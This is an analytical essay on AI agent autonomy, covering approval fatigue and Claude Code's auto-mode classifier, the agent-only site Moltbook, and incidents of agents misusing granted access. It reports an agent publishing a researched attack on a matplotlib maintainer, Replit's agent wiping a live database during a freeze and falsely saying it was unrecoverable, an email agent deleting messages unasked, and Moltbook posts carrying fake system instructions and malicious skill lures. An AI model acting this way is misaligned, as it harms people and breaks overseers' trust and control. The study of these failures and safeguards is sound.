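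HubSpot Breeze operates at autonomy levels L1 to L3 while a customer designs an agent, and at L5 when events trigger the finished agent automatically. HubSpot requires approval for actions by default, but customers can set agents to run in the background without it. These agents mostly work with the customer's own databases and internal tools, which limits the damage they can do elsewhere. Comet can also run at L5, but it does so on the open web.

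Breeze runs only on OpenAI's models, so OpenAI's models power both an agent that stops at the checkout and one that runs all night without human approval. Nearly all the products in the Index use GPT, Claude or Gemini models, yet they range from L1 to L5. This is good evidence that product makers and their customers determine much of an agent's freedom. However, the products may use different versions of those models and do different jobs, so this is not a controlled comparison.

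### Do people read what they approve?

Requiring approval protects people only if someone considers each request. The usual evidence for approval fatigue is that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) repeats this figure. It comes from one sentence in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which gives no dates, number of users or number of requests. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the rate at 97%.

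Neither figure proves that people have stopped reading the requests. If 97 out of 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve those 97. To measure attention, somebody has to insert a request that a careful person would refuse.

Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid testers through a research company. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, compared with about 5% when they had already seen 50 or more requests.

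The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had less to lose than a programmer on her own computer. The 13.6% figure may therefore understate how often real users would refuse. The fall from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue, but Anthropic does not say whether the timing of the command was random. If it wasn't, people who click through requests quickly could be overrepresented among those who saw the command late.

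Surveys by outside researchers have found similar results. Of the 107 software practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher because people tend to overstate their own diligence. One interviewee said reading each request defeats the purpose of a faster tool, since it means clicking something every ten seconds.

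*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. 64% said they often did so for at least one type. The share was almost as high, at 61%, among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code. Careful code review would not catch every harmful action, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

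Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to review requests less closely, and they did not make up for it with other safeguards.

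A similar decline appears when people review finished code. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agent-written code. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The approval rate for human-written code fell in the same projects over the same period, so a general relaxation of standards does not explain the change. The study interprets the change as approval becoming a reflex, though some reviewers may have learned which of the agents' changes they could safely trust.

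### How Claude Code stopped asking

Until March 2026, Claude Code users had two main ways to avoid constant permission requests. They could confine the agent to a sandbox, which took effort to configure, or turn off the checks. On 24 March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced a third option, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. It began as an opt-in preview for Team customers, and Anthropic made it available to all Claude Code users on 10 July.

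On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans. On 22 October, Anthropic said that it would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a later version of Claude Code in which interactive sessions in the terminal and in the editor VS Code start in auto mode on every plan. Exceptions include organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, and scripted runs with nobody at the keyboard. In current versions, those runs start in Manual mode, and Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless someone has allowed it in advance.

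In auto mode, the agent can read and search files without review. It can also make edits inside the project folder, which the user can undo. Most other actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages, go to the reviewing model, known as the classifier. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that errs towards blocking. If it decides to block, it examines the action again with more reasoning.

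The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. Anthropic removes the explanations so that a persuasive one cannot affect the verdict. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a project), and the agent tries to delete them from the shared server. The classifier should block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on her own machine.

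When the classifier blocks an action, the agent has to look for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system returns to manual approval. The classifier never approves some actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to take one of them must leave auto mode or run the command herself.

Anthropic says auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. Anthropic had earlier presented those questions as a safety property of Claude, so the new default weakens that check as well as replacing another.

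### How well the automated review works

Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. It wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history.

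In the study with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers blocked only six that the classifier had allowed. But Anthropic chose clearly dangerous commands, and the classifier's weakness is judging whether a user has consented. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites an independent stress test that used requests with ambiguous targets and scope, which test that weakness more directly.

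Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. An AI grader found that 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. Users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work, so the classifier may not account for the whole difference.

Trajectory Labs, an outside company, made 720 attempts to hijack Anthropic's latest models with hidden instructions in auto mode, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded without any permission checks. Most of the resistance therefore came from the models, so the test is weaker evidence for auto mode than the first result suggests.

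### Who should answer the request?

The strongest case for automated review comes from comparing it with what users were already doing. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. For those users, a classifier that misses one dangerous action in six is a large improvement. Auto mode also sets aside any user-written rules broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code.

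Anthropic acknowledged in its account of how the classifier works that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request. It called auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure" and still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves.

Automated review also gives Anthropic decisions that used to belong to users. Anthropic writes the classifier's fixed instructions and supplies more than twenty default rules about what to block. Users and organisations can change those rules and list the systems they trust, but most will probably keep the defaults. An inattentive user who approves a bad command usually endangers only what her agent can reach, while a blind spot in the classifier affects everyone who relies on it, and an attacker who finds one can use it repeatedly.

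The classifier also looks for danger, which is only one reason people step in. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% of developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51% because it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. An attentive user can tell even from a harmless command that the agent is solving the wrong problem. With auto mode on, she has to watch the agent or check the result to notice this.

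People do exercise judgement when the question is worth their time. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections were probably requests for changes, but they show that users were reading the plans. This suggests having people decide on the plan and the classifier check the steps.

Having people write their own rules in advance is less promising. Salerno and colleagues describe a study by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Some approved each action, some relied on automated review, and some wrote policies about which consequences to allow. The policies blocked less overreach than either of the other methods. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", which sent the decision back to them later, and a human explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

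I would therefore reject a simple choice between human control and control by the vendor.

Per-step approval in principle leaves the decision with the user, but the evidence suggests that many users have stopped making that decision. Automated review is probably safer for these users, provided that Anthropic's results hold up in independent tests, and it makes the vendor responsible for judging what the user meant.

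### Is an unchanged default a choice?

Claude Code users can decline to use auto mode as their default. The first session that starts in auto mode by default shows a notice with a link to an explanation, and users can press Shift+Tab to switch to Manual. Many users who had already chosen another default are asked whether to change it, and they keep their setting if they decline. Someone who reads the notice and carries on has accepted auto mode in a limited sense.

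A user's acceptance of Auto mode as the default is weaker evidence of what she wants than an earlier user's decision to turn off permission requests. The old default, Manual, interrupted people constantly, which gave them a reason to look for the setting, and many changed it. Auto mode rarely interrupts anyone, so a user who dislikes the idea may never be reminded that she can change it. Anthropic published its figures before the default changed, so they do not show how many people later returned to Manual.

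Some users who keep the default surely prefer it. Developers do change settings they care about. Only 27% of those surveyed by Wu, Wermke and colleagues usually kept their tool's default model. But when a user has made no choice, it is more accurate to say that the vendor granted the autonomy and the user left it in place. The agent has the same freedom either way, but the difference matters after an accident, when someone has to work out who decided it could act without asking.

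An employee may have no say in how much an agent can do. The company Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees through settings that its administrators control. Administrators at other companies can use the same settings to disable auto mode, which prevents employees from turning it on.

The October change affects people who have even less basis for a choice. Many users of the other Claude apps do not program and have never had to judge a shell command. Anthropic says the safety data it published in August apply specifically to Claude Code, so they do not show how well automated review works when an agent handles someone's email or documents.

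## How autonomous were the agents on Moltbook?

Moltbook is a discussion site, laid out like Reddit, whose rules allow only AI agents to post. Matt Schlicht, the head of Octane AI, opened it in the last week of January 2026, and more than 150,000 agents registered within three days. Some posted about their own consciousness, some promoted a religion about lobsters, and some declared humanity obsolete. People who saw screenshots of the posts could not tell whether an agent had written a post unprompted or a person had told it to. Several groups of researchers have since tried to find out.

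### The site and its software

Most agents on Moltbook ran on OpenClaw. An owner installs OpenClaw on a computer and connects it to a model such as Claude or GPT. The agent can then read files, install new skills and run commands. To get the agent onto Moltbook, the owner sends it a sign-up link and the agent registers itself.

OpenClaw has a timer, called the heartbeat, that starts the agent at set intervals without waiting for a message. Moltbook's instructions set the interval at four hours or more (Ning Li, *The Moltbook Illusion*, 2026). At each heartbeat, the agent reads recent posts, may write something, and then sits idle until the next one. Another account can also trigger an immediate reply by mentioning the agent.

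Owners shape what their agents write through plain text files. One, SOUL.md, describes the agent's character, including its tone, interests and limits. Others hold its posting rules and its memory from one session to the next. Moltbook also supplies a file, SKILL.md, which explains how to use the site and suggests topics, such as "share something you helped your human with today". An owner might write in SOUL.md that her agent is a gloomy philosopher who distrusts people, and find the next morning that it has written a gloomy post about people. She neither wrote the post nor asked for it, but anyone who had read the file could have expected a post like it.

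The first commentators took little account of these files. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called Moltbook "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently, and was struck that agents were discussing how to speak privately. Elon Musk described it as "the very early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI progress is supposed to outpace human understanding. According to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*, Willison called the content "complete slop" and argued that the agents were replaying science fiction from their training data. Karpathy soon changed his mind and called the site "a dumpster fire". Harlan Stewart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that several of the most popular screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed on the site. His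 institute warns of catastrophic risks from AI, so he had no obvious motive to play the story down.

Meta confirmed on 10 March that it had bought Moltbook, and Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr joined Meta's Superintelligence Labs. At the time, the site claimed about 2.8 million registered agents and 2 million posts. Agents seem to have kept using it. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026, revised in October) analyses over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from only about 185,000 active agents, so most of the registered accounts have probably never posted.

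### How people influenced the posts

People could influence Moltbook in at least four ways, which leave the agent with very different amounts of autonomy.

| What the person does | What the agent still contributes | Likely timing of posts |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the agent's character and rules | The topic and wording of each post, within those rules | Follows the heartbeat |
| Prompts the agent to make a particular post | Mostly the wording | Whenever the person is at the computer |
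| Posts directly under the agent's name | Nothing | Irregular by hand, regular with a script |
| Runs many accounts | Anything from nothing to most of the content | Often bursts of posts seconds apart |

People could easily post as agents. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes how a person could send a post to the site with a simple web request, and Moltbook could not check whether a model had written it. Wiz also found a key to the entire database in the site's public code, all of which Schlicht had said was written by AI. Anyone with the key could take over any agent's account or edit any post. Moltbook fixed the flaws within hours after Wiz reported them on 31 January. The findings show that people could impersonate agents, but not how often they did. In early February, Moltbook added a test that agents must solve before posting, though a person can solve it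 by hand or with a language model.

The exposed database listed about 17,000 owners behind 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Wiz concluded that the "revolutionary AI social network was largely humans operating fleets of bots". But the count measures only ownership. A person who owns 88 agents cannot give each much attention, so agents in a large fleet could run with less human involvement than an agent whose owner has only one.

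The average is misleading because a few people created huge numbers of accounts. Afisha Daily's *Появилась соцсеть для ИИ-агентов*, a Russian news report, says that Gal Nagli, the Wiz researcher who wrote up the database flaw, registered 500,000 accounts with a single OpenClaw agent. If Moltbook's total included them, they made up a third of it. Li found only 22,020 accounts that had posted or commented by 5 February.

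### Measuring the gaps between posts

Li looked for human influence in the timing of posts. An agent should post at regular intervals if the heartbeat triggers its posts, and irregularly if a person is prompting it.

Li calculated the time between consecutive posts for every account with at least five posts, and dropped gaps of less than a second as duplicates. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the gaps (roughly, how far they typically are from their mean) divided by the mean. Dividing by the mean allows a fair comparison between an agent that posts every four hours and one that posts every twelve.

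Suppose an agent's gaps are 4.0, 4.1, 3.9 and 4.0 hours. The mean is 4.0 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.07, so the coefficient of variation is about 0.02. Another agent has gaps of 0.1, 0.2, 12 and 0.5 hours. The mean is 3.2 hours and the standard deviation is about 5.1, so the coefficient is about 1.6. Li classified accounts with a coefficient below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced, and those in between as unclear.

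The revised paper covers 226,938 posts from Moltbook's first two weeks. Of the 9,838 accounts with enough posts to classify, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and 29.9% were unclear. The remaining accounts, 82% of the total, had posted fewer than five times.

A low coefficient shows that an account posts on a schedule, but not who chose the content. A person could write fifty advertisements and have a script post one every two hours, and Li's method would classify the account as autonomous. Many of the accounts may have worked in a similar way. Those that Li classified as autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day, whereas an agent that checks the site every four hours does so only six times. An agent could post twice at each check, but its gaps would then alternate between very short and long, which would push its coefficient close to 1.0. So at least half of these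 accounts were probably running on a faster timer than Moltbook's recommended heartbeat.

An agent that follows its heartbeat but doesn't always post will also look less autonomous than one that posts every time. If it posts at a random half of its heartbeats, some gaps will be four hours, others eight or twelve, and its coefficient will average about 0.7. Li's method would classify it as unclear, even though nobody prompted it and the model was also choosing whether to post.

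Elsewhere in the paper, Li treats machine-like timing as a sign of human control. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, almost a third of all those collected up to 5 February. When two of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li concludes, probably correctly, that a person was running a script, although a later check found the comments more varied than expected from a single operator. The timing test ignores comments, which is the only reason it did not count this activity as autonomous. It would have counted a similar script as autonomous if the script had published posts at regular intervals.

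### The shutdown as an experiment

Moltbook went offline because of its security flaws and came back on 3 February. Li treats the shutdown as a natural experiment, an event that affects groups differently without a researcher arranging it. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This difference is Li's main confirmation that irregular timing reveals human influence.

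However, Moltbook had cancelled every agent's login, so even owners who otherwise left their agents alone had to reconnect them. The first accounts to return belonged to people who quickly noticed that the site was back. These people may also prompt their agents more often, but an owner can watch the site closely without writing her agent's posts.

Li's explanations of the restart also conflict. In the account above, regular agents returned later because their owners had to notice the outage and log them in. But Li also reports that 47.9% of accounts looked autonomous between 3 and 6 February, and says this is because heartbeat-driven agents needed no manual work and so resumed before human operators. If the method predicts both late and early returns by regular agents, the shutdown cannot test it.

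The 36.9% baseline comes from an older version of the study. Li's draft of 7 February classified 7,807 accounts, and 2,877 of them (36.9%) had a coefficient above 1.0. The revised paper, dated five days later, requires more posts per account and covers more days, which raised the overall share to 54.8%. But it still compares the early returners with 36.9% and reports the same test statistic as the draft. Using 54.8% as the baseline reduces the difference from 51 percentage points to 33. That figure is provisional, because the early returners' share, 87.7%, also comes from the draft and needs recalculating.

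More seriously, the shutdown itself could make regular agents look irregular. Li describes removing gaps of under a second but does not mention removing the gap left by the outage, which the paper puts at 44 hours. An agent that posts exactly every four hours, goes silent during the outage and resumes promptly might have a record of 20 gaps of 4 hours and one of 48. The mean gap would be 6.1 hours and the standard deviation 9.4, giving a coefficient of variation of about 1.5, so Li's method would classify the agent as human-influenced.

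Any agent that kept to this schedule before and after the outage would have scored above 1.0, even if its record covered the full two weeks that Li studied. The outage left a long gap in the records of accounts that had been active before it, which could explain why so many early returners looked irregular. Agents that joined afterwards had no such gap. This may also help explain why 39.3% of accounts looked autonomous between 7 and 10 February, compared with 15.3% over the whole period. Li points out that shorter periods also make accounts look more regular, because there is less time for irregularities to appear. Li could settle the matter by recalculating every coefficient with the outage excluded.

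The paper's dates are also inconsistent. According to Li's methods section, the site went down at 17:35 UTC on 31 January and returned at 13:25 on 3 February, an outage of 68 hours. But the security firm 10a Labs found in a separate study that two accounts published more than 500 posts on 31 January after the supposed shutdown. The site probably went down on 1 February, the date in Li's introduction, which would make the outage 44 hours. Yet Li also counts 101 comments on 2 February, when the site should have been offline all day on either date.

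### Do other signs agree with the timing?

In the February draft, Li gave another argument for the method. Accounts with irregular timing were more likely to have owners with no followers on X (28.5% in the most irregular group, compared with 18.3% in the most regular). They also scored higher for promotional and other suspicious content. Li argued that one would not expect these independent signs to converge on the same accounts if the timing were merely random.

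In the revised paper, neither content nor ownership has a statistically significant association with timing. By the draft's reasoning, this counts against the method. Li instead concludes that the three measures capture different aspects of human influence. That is possible, since an owner can prompt an agent to write a thoughtful post or schedule it to post advertisements. The revised content measure was also cruder, because it searched for set patterns instead of using a language model's judgement. But Li must now rely mainly on the shutdown to validate the method, and the evidence there is the weakest.

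Li wrote the study in under three weeks with extensive help from AI coding tools, and warns that errors may remain. The collection of posts also appears incomplete, although Li describes it as exhaustive. In *MoltNet*, a study of Moltbook's first month, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted 356,389 posts about a single cryptocurrency token on 9 February alone, which is more than Li's entire collection up to 10 February. Moltbook may have deleted the spam before Li gathered the data. If it did not, the missing posts could distort the results, because each one turns two gaps between posts into one longer gap.

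### Where the famous posts came from

Li's most widely repeated conclusion is that none of six viral themes began with a clearly autonomous agent. For each theme, Li searched for the earliest post containing certain keywords, checked the timing of that account's posts, and compared how common the theme was before the shutdown and after the restart.

| Theme | Timing of the first account | How far its share of posts fell | Li's verdict |
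|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human |
| Crustafarianism, the lobster religion | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human |
| Hostility to humans | Unclear | 7.2-fold | Human |
| Talk of "my human" | Unknown | 3.9-fold | Suggested by Moltbook |
| Secret languages | Unknown | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

Li therefore attributes three themes to people from their timing. The fourth, hostility to humans, began with an account whose coefficient was 0.88, and Li's draft classified it as mixed. The revised paper adds a rule that a theme probably came from people if its share of posts more than halved after the restart. Li reasons that such a theme needed people to keep it going, and that those people had lost their connection to the agents.

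However, a theme's share can also fall because agents and people post more about other things. In the draft, whose data ended on 5 February, talk of secret languages was slightly more common after the restart than before it. With five more days of posts, it was 1.6 times less common. A flood of advertisements can explain this decline, but the shutdown cannot easily do so, because the decline began after the site was running again. Adding the same five days increased the fall in anti-human posts from about 3-fold to 7-fold.

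The keyword searches are also broad. The search for consciousness included the word "existence", and the search for hostility included "humans are", which would also match compliments, so the earliest match may not be the post that other agents copied. Li considers the first post about consciousness more consistent with careful human writing because it compared error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, but a modern language model can easily produce such a comparison.

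The lobster religion is the hardest case to judge. Li dates it to a post on 29 January announcing that the "Church of Molt" was open and had 63 seats left for prophets, and thinks the joke reads as if a human wrote it. Afisha Daily relays a user's claim that his agent invented the faith while he was asleep, built a website for it and started preaching. The tenets on that website include "memory is sacred" and "the heartbeat is prayer", which draw on OpenClaw's vocabulary. A model with OpenClaw's configuration files in its context could have turned those terms into tenets, but an owner could also have done so as a joke. Determining which happened would require the agent's logs and its SOUL.md file from that night.

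Talk of "my human" is the only theme with a documented source. The phrase appeared in 17.2% of posts before the shutdown, and Moltbook's SKILL.md file used it in a suggested topic. An agent could write about its human on its regular heartbeat without a prompt from its owner, but the topic still came from a person or from the AI assistant that built the site for him.

There is still no good evidence that an agent started any of these themes without human direction, and those who announced the singularity would need such evidence to support their claim. But Li's results do not establish that people prompted more than half of the accounts. The 54.8% figure is not a sound estimate, because the method is unreliable and there were no posts known to be prompted or unprompted to check it against.

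### What agents did without being asked

An agent on its heartbeat can post for days without further instructions. The famous screenshots barely represent the resulting activity across the whole site. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) grouped 4,943 posts with more than 50 comments each. The largest group, with 294 posts, was about how agents can retain memories between sessions. Another 198 posts were about karma, the site's reputation points, and 113 were about whether the skills that agents download are safe. There were 38 posts about an AI church and 20 about human extinction.

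The agents commented a lot but rarely held a conversation. Feng, Huang and colleagues studied 148,335 accounts and found that 65.6% of posts received no comments. Only 0.5% of comments were in exchanges that included a reply to another reply. Pairs of agents commented on each other's posts 2.9% of the time. Li put this rate at about 1% in the first weeks, compared with 20 to 30% in typical human networks.

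The software's design explains much of this. Every few hours, an agent receives a list of recent posts, comments on some of them and goes idle. In Li's data, 85.9% of first contacts between two agents happened on a new post with few upvotes. An agent has little reason to interact with the same account twice unless its files include an instruction to return to a conversation or someone mentions it.

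De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that Moltbook nonetheless shared several statistical patterns with human communities. A few accounts and posts attracted most of the activity, and interest in a post faded over time. But agents can produce such patterns without having social motives. If a site displays popular posts more prominently, those posts will gain more attention whether the readers are people or programs. The main difference was that upvotes on Moltbook did not rise in proportion to the size of a discussion, whereas in human communities they tend to.

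The public descriptions of agents on Moltbook were poor predictors of what they posted. Feng, Huang and colleagues measured how closely each post matched its author's description, then shuffled the posts among agents to see how well they matched by chance. They set a threshold that 5% of the shuffled pairs exceeded. The real figures were 5.8% for posts, barely above chance, and 11% for comments. The average match also weakened during an agent's first week.

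This could mean that agents drifted from the characters their owners gave them, perhaps because each one was responding to whatever it had just read. But a short public description is not the full SOUL.md file, and the owner may have given other instructions. More than half of all the posts in the collection came from one token-trading scheme, mbc-20, and an agent posting the scheme's standard commands will not match any personality description. Separating the character file's influence from the model's requires a controlled experiment, such as the one that varied agents' personality, model and guardrails.

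The scheme also produced the most plausible example of spontaneous social behaviour on the site. On 9 February its posts made up 96% of everything published, and other agents objected. One complained that "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam". Feng, Huang and colleagues found 886 distinct posts discussing the scheme in communities devoted to other subjects, 305 of them complaints. Some came from communities that the spam had not reached. An owner could have told an agent to write any of these complaints, but few owners had a reason to. A model that reads a page full of spam and has to write something is likely to complain, because people have so often complained about spam.

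Feng, Huang and colleagues interpret the complaints as agents enforcing the norms of their communities. That may be too strong, since a complaint enforces a norm only if it changes someone's behavior. They also report that agents posted more after receiving many upvotes. But they measured this by the share of an agent's posts that came after its most popular one, which would also be high if that post happened to come early.

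People other than an agent's owner could also influence it. Every post on Moltbook became part of the text that other agents read, so a stranger could put instructions to them in a post. 10a Labs used a language model to classify 228,684 posts and found 18.3% to be harmful. Most of those were in a category for manipulative rhetoric, including flattery and appeals to fear, which the researchers warn may be too broad. The 1.5% in the malicious category are better established because a security expert reviewed the posts that the model had flagged.

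Some of these posts were requests for agents to download a new skill from an unknown server or run a command that would give a stranger control of the owner's computer. Another was an offer of free access to a Claude model through a service that could have read everything the agent sent. In one spam campaign on 31 January, two accounts published 1,884 posts containing fake system instructions to upvote and follow those accounts. 10a Labs thinks one person probably ran both.

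10a Labs describes the agents as having "delegated agency", because people write the instructions and software carries them out in circumstances those people do not control. An agent running on its heartbeat while its owner sleeps may still be following a person's instructions, such as those in a stranger's post it has just read. 10a Labs counted the malicious posts but did not measure how many agents obeyed them.

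## What harm have agents done with the permissions they were given?

Between July 2025 and February 2026, one agent deleted a company's live database, another deleted a researcher's email, and a third published an attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. Each agent used access that its owner had given it, and none needed abilities that only the newest models have.

| Case | What the owner had permitted | What the agent chose to do | Capability the harm required | Setting that would have prevented it |
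|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matplotlib, February 2026 | Submitting code, answering comments and publishing a blog, all without review | Research and publicly attack the person who rejected its code | Searching the web and writing persuasively | The owner's approval before a blog post goes online |
| Replit, July 2025 | Running commands on an app and its live database | Run a destructive command during a freeze on changes | Running one database command | Separate databases for testing and live use |
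| OpenClaw inbox, February 2026 | Reading and managing email | Delete messages without waiting for confirmation | Calling a delete function | A block or approval requirement on deletion |

Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* notes that permission to use a tool does not authorise every use of it. A purchasing agent may be free to compare offers but not to place an order. Both deletions were unauthorised in that sense, because the owners had told the agents to hold off, but nothing in the software stopped the agents. The attack on the programmer is harder to classify, because the agent's owner had prohibited very little.

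### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a small change meant to make the library faster. According to Willison, the agent was responding to a task labelled "Good first issue". Its website, *About MJ Rathbun*, described it as a scientific programmer that fixed bugs in open-source research software.

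Shambaugh rejected the change. Matplotlib accepts new code only if a human can show that they understand it, and he had written up this task to give beginners practice. He says in his second post about the affair that he spent longer describing the problem than fixing it would have taken. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile and depended too much on the machine, so they would have rejected it from a human too.

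The agent replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words in which it accused Shambaugh of prejudice. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh says the agent went through his past contributions to argue that he was a hypocrite, searched the web for personal information about him and presented invented details as fact. It also claimed that he felt threatened by AI and was protecting "his little fiefdom". In a second post, the agent listed lessons it had learned, including "Fight back". It then apologised, but the first post stayed online and the agent kept submitting code to other projects.

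Shambaugh was unusually well prepared. He recognised the author as an agent, knew how OpenClaw worked, and drafted a public reply the same day. Still, about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, generally where people had followed a direct link to its blog. The technology site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations from him that an AI tool had made up, and it withdrew the article. He says the attack was ineffective against him but thinks it would work on someone with a secret to hide.

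### What the owner said

The owner came forward anonymously about a week later. Shambaugh's fourth post, which the AI Incident Database reproduces under the title *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), quotes the owner's statement. The owner said the agent was a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran on a sandboxed virtual machine with its own accounts, so it could not leak the owner's personal data. The owner also switched it between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything it was doing.

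The owner had told the agent to set its own reminders to look for projects, submit code and respond to comments. The owner had also told it to blog often, so that the owner could read about its work instead of receiving messages. When the agent checked with the owner about a comment on its code, the owner usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

The owner denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. One line of the owner's statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but it comes between two denials and is probably missing a "not". The owner says they told the agent only to "act more professional" after it reported that people had reacted badly. The owner did not explain why they kept it running for six days after the attack.

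The owner also published the agent's SOUL.md file, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to have strong opinions, push back against anyone who tried to intimidate it and support free speech. Its "only real rule" was not to be an asshole or leak private information, and everything else was "fair game". The writer Theahura, whom Shambaugh quotes, considers this a tame configuration because it contains no instruction to be malicious. The file does lack such an instruction, but the agent was likely to have its code rejected, and the file gave it several reasons to argue with a rejection and almost no reason to accept one.

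The agent may have written some of the file itself. OpenClaw's default version includes an invitation for agents to update it, and the owner could not say when the lines about standing firm and free speech had appeared. Some sentences contain spelling mistakes that look human, while others read like AI writing. Making the file read-only would have stopped the agent from changing its character, but the owner might have written the combative lines anyway.

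### How much of this can be checked?

Anyone could read the rejected code, the agent's comments and its blog posts. The times of its activity on GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code, are also public. In his third post, Shambaugh used them to show that the agent worked at regular intervals for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, without the break a person would have needed for sleep. He also showed that it published the attack eight hours into that period.

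The length and regularity of that activity are good evidence that software was running the account, but much weaker evidence that nobody ordered the attack. The owner could have sent a one-line instruction at any point in the 59 hours without leaving a trace on GitHub. Li's timing test could not show who chose the content of posts on Moltbook for the same reason. Most of Shambaugh's other clues have this problem too. The agent produced two posts of around 1,000 words, with research, faster than a person could have by hand, and its punctuation and style differ from the owner's. These facts suggest that a model wrote the attack, but they don't show what prompted it.

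The claims about the sandbox, the switching between models, the light supervision, the absence of an order and the SOUL.md file all rest on the owner's word. The agent posted a nearly identical copy of the file, but on a website the owner could edit, so the copy isn't independent confirmation. The agent also commented that it received no guidance to avoid arguments until after the attack. In the same comment it claimed to have deployed itself, and Shambaugh gives the comment little weight.

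Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted without instruction or approval, 20% that the owner directed it or approved the attack, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an agent. For the last possibility, he cites an estimate that 54% of Moltbook's activity came from humans posing as bots. This appears to be Li's unsound figure, so the 5% is probably too high. The split between the first two possibilities depends on how far he trusts the owner, who had an obvious reason to play down their part.

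Whether the owner ordered the post matters for prevention, though Shambaugh argues that it hardly matters to the rest of the world, because either way personal attacks have become easy to produce and hard to trace. Requiring the owner to approve each post would probably have stopped this one if nobody ordered it, but if the owner did, only a refusal by the model or action by GitHub could have helped. Shambaugh says ChatGPT and Claude refuse such requests on their own websites, but nobody has established which model wrote the attack.

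Ordinary tool permissions would not have helped much either. The agent submitted code, commented and published its blog through the same GitHub command-line program, so an owner who allowed that program allowed all three. The owner would have had to require approval specifically for publishing to the website. The sandbox protected the owner's data, as intended, but it did not protect Shambaugh.

### Two deletions and an instruction to ask first

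In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. By his account on X, he had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then told him that the data could not be restored, but the restore function worked when he tried it.

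Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged the deletion, so the evidence for it does not rest on Lemkin's account alone. Masad said Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones and was working on a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. According to *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), the publicity forced an update to the agent. The failure was partly Replit's, because its product gave the agent Lemkin was using for development access to the live data, which he could not easily have blocked with a setting.

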